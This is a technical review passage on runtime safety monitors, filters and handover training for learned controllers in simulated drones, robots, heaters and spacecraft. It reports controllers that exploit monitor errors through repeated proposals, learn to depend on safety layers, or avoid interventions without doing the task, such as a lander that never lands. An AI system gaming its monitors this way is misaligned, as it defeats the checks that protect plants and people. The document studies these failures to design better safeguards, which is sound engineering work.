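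Sinha and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated drone that has to cross a road and can land safely on either side. Their planner kept the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only when it had found a plan that would reach the far side. A comparison planner looked for a landing spot only after the camera failed, and it landed the drone on the road. These drone tests used a perfect alarm.

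The aircraft tests used the calibrated threshold, with 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. The fallback was to brake to a stop. The share of missed faults stayed within the limit at every tolerance, and false alarms were close to zero at tolerances as low as 5 per cent. With a 10 per cent tolerance, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80 per cent of the runs that the system stopped would have ended in failure, so fewer than a fifth of its stops were unnecessary. The method has no way to return control to the network after a fault.

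### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Another response to shifting conditions is to keep calibrating during operation. Adaptive conformal inference changes the tolerance after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the last prediction was wrong by more than the allowed margin and 0 otherwise, α is the target error rate, and λ sets how fast αₜ adjusts. Errors lower αₜ, which widens the margin.

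*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses this rule to time handovers. Its method, adaptive conformal filtering, relies on a learned function that estimates how safe the plant will remain if it takes a proposed action and then behaves as safely as it can. One step later, the new observation shows whether the estimate was too high. The filter lowers each new estimate by a margin based on past errors and switches to a backup controller if the result is too low.

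With a target of 20 per cent and λ = 0.05, each over-optimistic estimate lowers αₜ by 0.04, and each acceptable one raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one estimate in five is too optimistic. If αₜ starts at 0.2, the error rate must be within 3 percentage points of the target after 600 steps. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It limits how often, in the long run, the learned safety value falls too low. Nobody has proved that the backup controller, which is also learned, is safe.

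The first test used a simulated car driven by a PID controller that ignores obstacles. The table gives step counts averaged over runs of about 600 steps.

| Conditions | Unsafe steps: no filter | Unsafe steps: fixed threshold | Unsafe steps: adaptive | Backup in control: fixed threshold | Backup in control: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
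| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both random | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

The adaptive filter used the backup more, so a higher fixed threshold might have achieved some of the same improvement. But greater use of the backup does not explain the results of a second simulation, which had a learned main controller. The backup was in control for 435 of 1,000 steps with the fixed threshold and 463 with the adaptive one at a 10 per cent target, but unsafe steps fell from 140 to 20. The car reached far fewer goals with either filter, averaging 1.16 per run with the fixed threshold and 0.80 with the adaptive one, compared with 5.92 without a filter. These tests counted a step as unsafe when the learned safety value was too low, so the filter was partly judged by its own estimate of safety.

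The standard update also reacts the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, multiply the error by 1 + βc, where c is the severity of the resulting violation on a scale from 0 to 1 and β is a chosen weight. With β = 4, the worst violation counts five times as much as a harmless error. They report fewer and less severe violations than with the standard update. Their guarantee still concerns long-run averages, so it offers little protection to a plant that a single violation would destroy.

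Self-adjustment is riskier when the monitor never finds out which alarms were right. Such a monitor may try to keep its alarm rate constant by raising its threshold after every alarm and lowering it after every quiet check. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, calculates how this can hide a persistent fault. With a target alarm rate of 10 per cent, an adjustment speed of 0.05 and scores whose normal noise has a standard deviation of 1, a fault that suddenly raises the score by 1 produces 20 extra alarms in total, after which the alarm rate returns to normal with the fault still there. A fault that raises the score by 0.0005 per check increases the alarm rate only from 10 to 11 per cent, however long it continues, even though the score would be 8 standard deviations too high after 16,000 checks.

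Atarmla also proves a limit on what any monitor that must tolerate slow drift can detect. Suppose a monitor must not exceed a permitted rate of false alarms when a thermometer drifts by up to 0.1 °C a day in either direction. A fault that adds 0.2 °C a day to a normal drift of −0.1 °C produces the same readings as a normal drift of +0.1 °C. The monitor therefore can't detect this fault at a rate higher than the permitted false-alarm rate, even if the fault continues for months.

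### Testing commands one at a time

A monitor can also apply its threshold to each proposed command. Many learned planners propose another command when the monitor rejects the first, or generate several and pick the best that passes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how these repeated proposals undermine a test that looks strict. Suppose every proposed command is unsafe and the test wrongly accepts each one 5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that an unsafe command gets through within k tries is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 0.40 for 10 tries and 0.92 for 50.

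As with false alarms, the result depends on how correlated the test's errors are. If the test makes the same error on every command, the probability stays at 5 per cent. If its errors never coincide, the probability rises by 5 percentage points with each try and reaches 100 per cent after 20. This can happen even when the planner isn't adversarial. *SentryVLA* (2026), which scores candidate actions for a robot, therefore limits its conformal guarantee to a single sampled action and doesn't extend it to the one finally selected.

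Wan and colleagues solve this by certifying the whole set of allowed commands before the controller chooses. The probability that the set contains any unsafe command is then at most 5 per cent, so the controller can try any number of them. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a limit on accepting unsafe commands to hold for every possible controller, including one that searches for the monitor's mistakes.

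One way to build the set is to work out which states the plant could be in and allow only commands that are safe in all of them. If a tank's thermometer reads 80 °C and is accurate to within 2 °C, the monitor allows only heater settings that are safe at every temperature from 78 to 82 °C. All the statistical risk is then in the estimate of the state. With several sensors, every sensor's interval has to be correct at the same time, and thirteen independent 95 per cent intervals are all correct only 51 per cent of the time.

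The risk of each decision still adds up over a run, as in Goodall and Belardinelli's guarantee, and the chance that the backup controller or its safety proof fails adds to that risk. The learned controller must also have no route to the actuators that bypasses the monitor, and the monitor must not relax its test because the controller reports high confidence. Under these conditions, engineers can retrain or replace the learned controller without redoing the safety argument.

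### When two states look the same

Wan and colleagues' second result applies however the monitor sets its threshold. Take the slipped thermometer again. When it reads 50 °C, the water could be at 50 °C with a sound thermometer, in which case the tank needs heat, or at 80 °C with a slipped one, in which case heating is dangerous. Let α be the probability that the monitor allows an unsafe command in the hot tank, and β the probability that it refuses to allow heating in the cold one. Let δ now be the total variation distance between the information that the monitor receives in the two cases. Then

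α + β + δ ≥ 1

The probability of allowing heat can differ between the two tanks by at most δ, because the monitor's only input is the readings. If the readings are identical, δ is 0, and a monitor that allows heating in the cold tank 90 per cent of the time must allow it in the hot tank just as often. To keep both kinds of error at 5 per cent, δ must be at least 0.9.

The proof assumes that some command is safe in one state and unsafe in the other, and that the monitor follows a fixed procedure for gathering information and deciding. It does not assume that the plant is linear or that the noise has a particular distribution. The procedure may include experiments, such as changing the heater setting and watching the response, but these help only if the two states respond differently.

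A plant with ambiguous readings can still be safe. Engineers can clamp the thermometer so that it cannot slip, which rules out the second state. Alternatively, the monitor can allow only commands that are safe in both states, or hand over to a backup controller that is safe in both. The factory's conventional rules would not be a safe backup if they read the same thermometer, because they too would heat the tank after a slip. A second thermometer in its own pocket would raise δ, since the two readings would disagree when one thermometer slipped.

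## How is a controller trained to give up control?

A monitor with a threshold takes command from the learned controller without involving it in the decision. Engineers can also include the handover in training, where its effect on the controller's reward determines what the controller learns. Ending the episode at a limit or penalizing each intervention teaches the controller to stay away from limits. If designers train a second agent to decide when to take over, the controller need not learn anything about handovers. Giving the controller a "hand over" action with its own penalty is the only one of these methods that teaches it to request a handover.

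### Ending the episode at a limit

In the classic pole-balancing exercise, the simulator stops the run when the pole tilts past a fixed angle. If each step with the pole upright earns 1 point, a controller that lets the pole fall at step 40 of 200 loses the other 160 points. It therefore learns to keep the pole inside the limit without anyone having to choose a penalty for falling.

This works only if ordinary steps earn a positive reward. On the factory's heating network, the reward consists of penalties. Suppose a normal step loses 1 point and a seven-day training episode has 3,360 steps. A controller that overheated the tank and tripped the cut-out after 50 steps would lose 50 points instead of 3,360, so it would learn to trip the cut-out as soon as possible. To prevent this, the designer would have to add a constant to each step's reward or penalize the trip heavily.

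Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, replace the hand-picked limit with an emergency stop learned from an expert, which can be a person or an existing controller. They record the expert's runs and estimate h(s), the chance that a run visits state s. They then remove the least-visited states, keeping the sum of h(s) over the removed states at or below an allowance ξ. If the learner enters a removed state, the episode ends with no further reward.

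With H steps per episode and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, the best controller under these stops earns at most ξH less than the expert. With an allowance ξ of 0.02 over 100 steps, it therefore loses at most 2 points, provided h(s) is exact. When h(s) comes from recorded runs, the proven bound is very loose. For a plant with 100 states, the bound guarantees a further loss of at most 5 points, with 95 per cent confidence, only after about 15 million recorded runs. In Ainsworth and colleagues' test on a simulated grid of slippery ice, ten runs were enough.

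Removing half the states of that grid barely changed the final reward and made learning much faster. For two plants with continuous states, the stops were set by a minimum and maximum for each variable. Without the stops, a pendulum controller at first spun the pendulum as fast as it could instead of balancing it. Many controllers for the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, flipped it over and scooted along. The stops cut off both behaviors early.

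Ainsworth and colleagues wanted faster learning, so it didn't matter how often the learner hit the stops. On real equipment, every stop would be a trip. The stops also leave the controller with no experience beyond the limits, so if a fault later pushes the plant past them, the controller is out of distribution and a backup has to take over.

### Charging for each intervention

A penalty can be combined with a backup controller that protects the plant during training. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, call their version SAILR. It compares two estimates of the chance of eventual damage. Q(s, a) is the chance if the plant takes the learner's proposed action a and the backup controls it afterwards. Q(s, μ) is the chance if the backup, μ, acts at once. The backup takes over when

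Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η

where η is a threshold. If the proposed action carries a 7 per cent risk, the backup's action 4 per cent, and η is 2 per cent, the backup takes over. If both carry a 90 per cent risk it does not, because it could not help. A real plant would need its interlock at that point.

In SAILR, the episode ends for the learner at the rejected action, with a penalty such as −1. The learner's data does not include what the backup does next.

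Wagener and colleagues prove a guarantee for the finished controller running alone, with no backup. If its training score is within ε of the best possible, its chance of damage is at most

Q(start, μ) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

Here Q(start, μ) is the estimated chance of damage if the backup runs the plant from the beginning, σ allows for errors in the estimates, and γ is the discount factor, which also gives later damage less weight. If σ, η and ε are small, the controller is almost as safe as the backup. Its reward is at most 2P/(1 − γ) + ε lower than that of a policy that would trigger an intervention with probability P.

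The safety guarantee is meaningful only if the errors are very small. With γ at 0.99, the formula multiplies σ and η by 100, so a threshold of 0.08 adds 8 to the upper limit on a probability, which can never exceed 1. Wagener and colleagues used a threshold of 0.08 in one version of their tests and 0.2 in another, so only the experiments provide evidence that those versions are safe.

In one of these experiments, a part of the half-cheetah had to stay within a range of heights. SAILR broke this limit orders of magnitude less often during training than three comparison methods. When the backup planned 16 steps ahead, the trained controllers were also safe without the safety layer. A simpler version predicted only the next step and ended the episode if the part was about to leave a slightly narrower range. With this version, the robot never broke the limit during training, but its controllers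 were consistently unsafe without the safety layer.

Wagener and colleagues think the simpler rule probably acted too late. Their proof requires that wherever the safety layer would reject one action, it would accept another. A robot that is already falling may have no acceptable action left, and a route that leads to the penalty can then score higher than a safe one. Suppose an unsafe route earns 1 point and leads, one step later, to an unavoidable intervention with a penalty of 1, while the safe route earns nothing. With γ at 0.99, the unsafe route is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the controller takes it. A larger penalty would fix this case, but discounting weakens late penalties, so that after 500 steps a penalty of 100 counts for only 0.66. Very large penalties also make learning unstable.

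A controller trained with an external kill switch or an interlock must also always have some action of its own that would avoid the trip. A designer should therefore apply the penalty at an earlier limit, where the controller can still avoid the trip.

Varying the penalty on the half-cheetah had the expected effect. Larger penalties made the controllers safer when they ran alone, and made them safe earlier in training, but lowered their reward. With the backup that planned ahead, any penalty above zero was enough, while the one-step rule needed a fairly large one. An earlier warning may therefore do more good than a bigger penalty. (Phan and colleagues' retraining after a handover uses a penalty of the same kind.)

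### Offering a handover as an action

*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) trains a policy to choose between "continue" and "deploy". The simulated aircraft, a six-rotor drone, has to stay inside a box of airspace. Deploying turns off the rotors and opens a parachute, and the autopilot never gets control back. The reward is 0 for each step inside the box, −1 for leaving it and −α for deploying. If the parachute always keeps the drone inside the box and rewards aren't discounted, deploying gives a higher expected reward once the chance of leaving the box without it exceeds α, or 10 per cent when α is 0.1.

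Learning was difficult because an abort ends the task. Reinforcement learning normally tries random actions to find out what they do. If the learner chose at random between the two options on 1 per cent of steps, it would open the parachute by chance on 0.5 per cent of steps, and fewer than 1 flight in 100 would last 1,000 steps. In the first experiments, the parachute opened in every flight, however rarely the learner acted at random. Lazarus and colleagues concluded that the random starting weights were probably the cause. They then fitted the starting weights to flights under a simple rule, which opens the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge of the box, and continued training from there.

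The wind varied from flight to flight, and without protection the drone left the box about a quarter of the time. The trained decision consistently gave a better trade-off between deploying and leaving the box than the fixed-distance rule. It used the drone's speed and the wind as well as the distance from the edge, so it could ignore a nearby edge if the drone was flying away from it.

In this study, a separate linear formula made the decision, and the autopilot learned nothing. Lazarus and colleagues chose a linear formula because engineers can inspect it. The same two options could be added to the learned controller's own list of actions, and the reward would work the same way. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) also use reinforcement learning for the switch in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*. They report that, on aircraft models,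 their method guarantees safety and leaves the untested controller in command more than existing methods do.

A limit on how often the system draws on a person can replace the penalty for doing so. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a scheme in which the system chooses at each step whether to act alone or to draw on the action that a person intends, which it may do for at most a set share of the running time. This suits an operator watching several machines, but the system could reach its limit just before an emergency.

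### What should an abort cost?

Suppose that finishing a task earns 1 point, an abort costs 20 and damage costs 1,000. If p is the chance of damage from carrying on, then carrying on is worth on average

(1 − p) · 1 − p · 1,000 = 1 − 1,001p

and aborting is worth −20. The two are equal when p is 21/1,001, so the best policy hands over once the chance of damage passes about 2.1 per cent. In general, the threshold is (F + A)/(F + D), where F is the reward for finishing, A the cost of an abort and D the cost of damage.

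A designer might set the damage penalty at 100, perhaps because a larger one makes learning unstable. The threshold for handing over then becomes 21/101, so the controller continues until the chance of damage reaches about 21 per cent. At a 10 per cent chance, it continues because the average reward for doing so is −9.1, which is better than aborting. If the penalty reflected the true severity of damage, the average would be −99.1, about five times as bad as an abort. With a penalty of 20 or less, the controller would never hand over. In both cases, the controller would have correctly learned to maximise the reward it was given.

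Discounting can cause the same error even when all three costs are right. If the damage or the successful finish would come 200 steps after the decision, a γ of 0.99 reduces its weight to 13 per cent, while the immediate cost of aborting counts in full. The threshold then rises from 2.1 to 15 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that this is the last chance to hand over. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance of a fault, the next reading will reveal it, and the backup can still recover the plant after that. Waiting is then worth 0.96 · 1 − 0.04 · 20 = 0.16, far better than aborting at once. A controller trained on whole episodes can learn to wait in such cases, but only if the simulator accurately models how long recovery remains possible.

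Published reward functions have failed much easier tests. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed this comparison scored the crash higher. None of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one was for a racing game. A common defence of mild crash penalties is that a controller given the full penalty early in training may learn never to move, much as the drone learned to open its parachute on every flight. The paper suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the controller improves.

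Even with the right costs, the controller needs a calibrated estimate of the risk, meaning that damage follows in 2 per cent of the cases where the estimate is 2 per cent, and likewise for every other value. If a controller estimates 1 per cent whenever the true chance is 5 per cent, it will carry on when it should abort, and its average result will be −49 instead of −20. The 2026 method *RBGA*, which chooses between a guide's action and a learned one for a robot hand, depends on the same kind of estimate. The proof that its costs stay within a limit assumes a maximum error in the cost estimates.

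Checking calibration near the threshold takes a lot of data. In 1,000 runs with a true risk of 2 per cent, about 20 would end in damage, but the count could easily be 12 or 28 by chance. No plant owner would allow that many damaging runs, so most of the data has to come from a simulator, and any errors in the simulator carry over into the estimates.

### Training a second agent to take over

*DESTA* (Mguni, Islam and colleagues, 2023; first posted in 2021) uses one agent for the task and another for safety. The task agent earns the ordinary reward. The safety agent sees each action the task agent proposes and can replace it with its own. It is penalized for every unsafe state the plant enters and receives a further fixed penalty, c, each time it intervenes, so it learns to intervene only when doing so lowers the expected future penalty for unsafe states by more than c. For example, if an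 unsafe state carries a penalty of 10 and c is 2, an intervention has to cut the chance of entering such a state by more than 20 percentage points.

In one test, an agent crosses a network of one-way routes. Reaching the goal earns 100, each step brings a penalty of 5, and each stop in an unsafe zone has a 50 per cent chance of bringing a penalty of 100. The shortest route runs through the unsafe zone, and the best safe route earns 70. DESTA found the safe route, while the comparison methods went through the unsafe zone. In a lunar-lander simulation, DESTA also had the lowest safety penalties during and after training.

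Mguni and colleagues prove that a version of their learning rule converges. Learning when to intervene by comparing value estimates, as in their theory, was unstable in practice, so they used a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for that decision instead. The proof therefore does not cover the system they tested. The safety agent also starts with no knowledge of which states are unsafe and has to learn from violations, which is acceptable in a game but not on a chemical reactor.

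The task agent receives no penalty when the safety agent overrules it, and it keeps any reward that the replacement action earns. It therefore has no incentive to request an override and little incentive to avoid needing one. The task agent doesn't have to learn at all. In some tests, Mguni and colleagues added the safety agent to a controller they had already trained without regard to safety, or to an ordinary route-finding algorithm.

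Recent work extends this division of labour. *RECREG* (2026) trains a task controller and a backup together, with the backup trained only to be as safe as possible. The states from which the backup is safe enough determine when the shield overrides the task controller. In *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* (2026), a general-purpose robot controller stays in command by default. A separate routing mechanism can switch control to specialists trained for particular stages of a task, return it to the generalist, and switch to the specialists again later. When control changes, the system discards any commands the outgoing controller has queued. This matters for robots that plan several commands ahead, because waiting for the queue to finish could delay the handover too long.

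Training can also move authority from the conventional controller to the learned one. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2026) starts training with a conventional controller making most of the decisions and ends with a neural network that runs without it.

### Learning how long to hold a command

The safety layer can also supervise when a controller acts. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) train a controller to choose both a command and how long the plant should hold it, τ. Longer holds reduce measurements and network traffic, but they also leave the plant unprotected for longer, because the safety layer checks it only when a new command is due.

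At each decision, the safety layer predicts a critical quantity q, such as the tilt of a pole, at the end of the hold:

q̂ = q + τ · dq/dt + (τ²/2) · d²q/dt²

The second derivative comes from a linear model. If q̂ is outside the limit, a linear backup controller supplies the command and holds it for the shortest time allowed. The learned controller earns reward for stability and long holds. It loses 100 points for each override, and 1,000 if the plant breaks a limit that ends the episode.

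Haroon and colleagues then trained controllers without the safety layer, removing both the override and its penalty. The table compares the average hold times of the best controllers with those of a classical rule, which picks the longest hold that its linear model predicts will be stable.

| Simulated plant | With safety layer | Without safety layer | Classical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s | 0.202 s |
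| Cart-pole | 0.308 s | 0.167 s | 0.212 s |
| Quadrotor (in a plane) | 0.281 s | 0.222 s | 0.080 s |

Removing the layer also roughly doubled the position error on the cart-pole, where a moving cart balances a pole, and tripled it on the quadrotor. The controllers therefore learned both longer holds and steadier control when a backup caught their mistakes. Removing the layer took away both the override and the penalty, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more. It also does not show how a controller trained with the layer would perform without it.

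A further comparison used a penalty without the override, and the training algorithm adjusted the size of the penalty automatically. On the same three plants, hold times were 21 to 52 per cent shorter than with the override, and the rate of safety violations reached 35 per cent on the quadrotor. On a more complex quadrotor, with a different learning algorithm, the penalty alone worked as well as the override, so the advantage of a hard override may depend on how the controller learns.

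With the long holds, the pendulum stayed up, but its total angle error was about 23 times what it was under the classical rule. On the cart-pole, the best controllers triggered the override on only 0.04 per cent of steps. When Haroon and colleagues made the plant 30 per cent lighter than in training, that figure rose to 13.9 per cent. The controllers had learned to avoid overrides on the training plant and lost part of that skill when the plant changed. Training on a wide range of masses removed the problem.

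### Has anyone tested a requested handover?

The difference between avoiding a handover and requesting one matters most when avoidance fails. A heating controller penalized in training for every intervention may learn to turn the boiler down at 80 °C. If a valve then sticks and the water keeps getting hotter, the controller can only keep choosing heater settings until the monitor or the cut-out acts. With a "hand over" action, it could give up control immediately.

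If a monitor is present during training, the designer has to penalise forced handovers more than requested ones, as well as adding the request action. A reliable monitor prevents the damage, so the controller never incurs the damage penalty that would make a request worthwhile. If requested and forced handovers both carry a penalty of 20, waiting for the monitor is always at least as good as requesting a handover. If the penalty for a forced handover is 50, the penalty for a requested one stays at 20, and finishing still earns 1, the controller should request a handover once the probability of a forced one exceeds 21/51, or about 41 per cent. To get earlier requests, the designer has to raise the penalty for forced handovers further or lower the penalty for requests.

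A limited search found no hardware test in which a learned controller requested its own handover. Lazarus and colleagues' parachute is the closest case, but both the drone and the parachute were simulated. SAILR, the learned emergency stops, DESTA and the hold-time controllers were also tested only in simulation. A hardware test would need to measure how many necessary handovers the controller requested before the monitor stepped in, and how many of its requests were unnecessary.

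## Does training with a safety layer make a controller depend on it or avoid it?

A controller trained behind a safety layer may never learn to keep the plant safe by itself, because the layer prevents the failures it would otherwise learn from. If interventions reduce reward, training encourages the controller to avoid them. It may do so by running the plant more safely, or by avoiding whatever triggers the monitor without making the plant safer.

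### Switching the layer off after training

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 controllers in simulation, ten for each of 88 set-ups. They tested each controller with and without its safety layer, and called it dependent if it performed significantly worse without the layer.

The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft starts 100 to 150 m from its target and has to come within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s. Its speed limit is about 0.5 m/s at 150 m and falls as it approaches.

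Hamilton and colleagues used four kinds of layer. Two were Simplex switches and two were barrier-type safety filters, and one of each pair used a safe region fixed in advance while the other simulated the backup controller. They compared five ways of training:

- no layer
- no layer, with a penalty for breaking a limit
- a layer without a penalty
- a layer with a penalty for each intervention
- a layer with "corrected actions", where the training data list the layer's command as if the controller had chosen it

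They repeated all this with PPO, an on-policy learning algorithm, which learns from the behaviour of its current policy, and SAC, an off-policy one, which can also learn from data that a different policy produced.

The table shows the PPO results for docking in two dimensions. The last column is the share of steps on which the spacecraft broke the speed limit after the safety layer was removed.

| Layer during training | Penalty per intervention | Docked, layer on | Docked, layer off | Speeding, layer off |
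|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, fixed region | No | 85% | 83% | 67% |
| Switch, fixed region | Yes | 88% | 89% | 0.2% |
| Switch, simulated backup | No | 92% | 34% | 84% |
| Switch, simulated backup | Yes | 73% | 46% | 36% |
| Filter, fixed region | No | 96% | 23% | 92% |
| Filter, fixed region | Yes | 93% | 80% | 39% |
| Filter, simulated backup | No | 96% | 19% | 93% |
| Filter, simulated backup | Yes | 95% | 77% | 43% |

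Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a safety layer sometimes makes controllers depend on it and always carries that risk. With identical settings, controllers became dependent under some random seeds but not others. The penalty made dependence less likely.

The docking rate alone may not show the problem. In the first row, removing the safety layer barely changes the docking rate, but the spacecraft then breaks the speed limit on two-thirds of its steps.

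A drop in performance without the layer also does not prove that the layer caused the bad habits. Hamilton and colleagues tested controllers trained with neither a layer nor a penalty for speeding. These controllers docked in 73 per cent of runs when the researchers added the switch with a simulated backup, and in 27 per cent without it. Their training had given them no reason to obey the speed limit. In the same tests, controllers trained without a layer but penalised for speeding docked in 91 per cent of runs with the switch and 93 per cent without it, and almost never sped.

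Some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Hamilton and colleagues trained four groups of ten controllers with a speeding penalty but no layer, apparently under the same conditions, and the groups' docking rates without a layer ranged from 68 to 93 per cent. The fall from 92 to 34 per cent is too large to dismiss as chance.

The intervention penalty may have been too small. It was 0.001 points per step, while docking earned 1 point and each step above the speed limit was penalized by at least 0.1 points. A controller that triggered the layer 150 times therefore lost only 0.15 points. Hamilton and colleagues leave the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

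On the pendulum, PPO controllers trained with the safety layer never needed it afterwards, except those trained on corrected actions. The pendulum's ordinary reward already favours staying upright, so safety and the task did not conflict.

Hamilton and colleagues also report that controllers trained with SAC depended less on the safety layer. The docking results are weak evidence for this, because SAC controllers docked in at most 6 per cent of two-dimensional runs, so removing the layer could hardly lower their success rate. Some SAC controllers still relied heavily on the layer to obey the speed limit. Those trained with the simulated-backup switch and a penalty broke the limit on 65 per cent of steps when the layer was removed.

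### What if the same filter stays in place?

Many plants would never run without their safety layer. For that case, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training through a perfect filter does not reduce final performance.

A perfect filter passes every command that is certain to keep the plant in the largest control-invariant set, where it can stay safe forever, and replaces every other command with one that does the same. Write φ(s, a) for the command that reaches the plant when the controller proposes a in state s, and A_safe(s) for the commands that the filter would pass. The theorem also assumes that:

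- every training run starts inside the safe set
- the plant, the filter and the reward function do not change over time
- rewards are bounded
- the same filter runs during training and afterwards

Suppose a heater has three settings. Low is worth 1 point and medium 3. High would be worth 5 but is unsafe, so the filter replaces it with medium. With the filter, proposing low earns 1 point and proposing medium or high earns 3. The best result is still that of the best safe setting, because the filter removes only the unsafe option.

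The proof applies this argument to every state. The value V(s) of the best policy satisfies a Bellman equation, which sets it equal to the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. The equation is the same whether the controller proposes any command through the filter or chooses only among safe ones:

max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)] } = max over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] }

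Here s′ is the next state. Because γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the best achievable reward is the same in both problems. A learning algorithm that converges on an ordinary problem of this kind also converges behind the filter, because the filter acts as part of the plant. The theorem does not cover how long this takes.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. A small wheeled robot either drove to a goal among pillars or circled quickly inside a square wall. They trained its controller with SAC on five random seeds and tried two filters. One simulated a recovery of up to 100 steps before accepting a command, and the other used a learned estimate of safety.

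The robot never broke a limit while training with the simulating filter. It did break limits while training with the filter that used a learned estimate, but less often than with either comparison method, CPO or ordinary SAC. Both filters led to final rewards at least as high as those of the comparison methods. On the circling task, training with the simulating filter also converged faster and reached the highest reward, probably because the robot spent less time on commands that would have taken it into the wall.

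Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense, so the experiments suggest that a good approximation can be enough. The violation counts cover only the training of the task controller. The fallback policy and safety estimate used by the filters needed another 2 million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the task controller.

### Do the two results conflict?

The theorem does not rule out a controller that depends on the filter. Behind the filter, requesting high heat and requesting medium heat both earn 3 points, so a controller that always requests high heat is optimal with the filter and dangerous without it. Oh and colleagues' proof covers operation with a filter, but most of the damage that Hamilton and colleagues found appeared without one.

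The two papers recommend different training rewards. Oh and colleagues need no intervention penalty, while Hamilton and colleagues found that one helps. With a penalty of 0.1, proposing high heat would earn 2.9 and proposing medium would still earn 3, so the penalty breaks the tie in favour of the safe proposal. It does not lower the best achievable reward, because the controller can always propose the command that the filter would have substituted. In theory any penalty above zero is enough, but a difference of 0.001 may be too small to learn from limited, noisy data.

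A layer can also hurt performance even while it is on, which makes the results harder to reconcile. In three-dimensional docking, PPO controllers trained with the simulated-backup filter docked in only 3 per cent of runs with the filter on. Controllers trained with a speeding penalty and no layer docked in 80 per cent of runs without the filter. The filter intervened on almost every step, so it was far from perfect and the theorem does not apply. An engineer usually cannot compute the largest safe set for a complicated plant, so cannot be sure in advance how much a real filter will reduce performance.

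### Adding a filter only after training

A controller can also perform badly because it has not adapted to the filter. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a controller through a learned filter on a version of the circling task, and it scored an average of 19.2 points. When they trained the controller without letting it adapt to the filter but still filtered its commands in the test, the average fell to 9.0 and the share of safe runs fell slightly, from 100 to 98.4 per cent. A controller trained from scratch through the finished filter scored 18.5, so the benefit did not depend on training the two together. Zhang and colleagues note that their filter only approximates a perfect one and has no formal guarantee.

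*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a simulated game. Two four-legged robots race to opposite ends of a small field, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Robots trained with a filter won 76.5 per cent of their games and avoided violations in 90 per cent. The four comparison methods taught safety through penalties, cost limits or ending the episode.

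Adding the same filter to the comparison controllers after training raised their safe rates by 3 to 22 percentage points, but changed their win rates by only −5 to +7 points. In a second game, where one robot attacks and the other defends, adding the filter after training lowered the win rates of three of the four methods by 10 to 22 points. Wu and colleagues explain that these controllers keep proposing unsafe commands in some states, so the filter interrupts them repeatedly. A controller trained inside the filter learns to "cooperate with the filter" and choose tactics that need fewer corrections.

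They also had a real robot play the attack-and-defence game against a person, with ten trials in each role. The robot trained through the filter succeeded in seven trials in each role, compared with five and six for the best alternative. The alternatives ran without a filter, so these trials don't show how much of the difference came from training with a filter and how much came from using one during the game.

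Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report testing the filter-trained controllers without the filter. A controller that cooperates with the filter may have learned to propose safe commands, or it may have learned which unsafe commands the filter will turn into useful ones.

### Avoiding interventions without doing the task

A penalty gives the controller a reason to avoid interventions, but there may be many ways to avoid them. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows this with a simulated lunar lander, which a supervisor stops when it descends too quickly near the ground. RLIF, an existing method that learns only to avoid interventions, taught the lander to avoid being stopped by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

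Their explanation starts from how often a policy takes each action a in each state s. Call this share d(s, a), and let φ(s, a) now be the probability that the supervisor intervenes there. The policy's intervention rate is

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a)

The intervention rate is a weighted sum, so the behaviours that minimise it form a flat face of the set of all possible behaviours. If the supervisor intervenes whenever the controller departs from the single best action, the face is a single point and avoiding interventions solves the task. If the supervisor forbids only one action in one state, the face contains a huge number of behaviours, most of which may be useless.

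Pronovost and colleagues propose a method called RIFT, which starts from an earlier policy π₀ that already contains some information about the task. It penalises the new policy for interventions and for moving away from π₀. In tests, all with simulated supervisors, the lander learned to land with both penalties in place. RIFT's advantage was greatest when interventions were rare or uninformative, and it also coped better with a supervisor that reacted late. It failed when the earlier policy had learned only from interventions, because that policy added no new information about the task.

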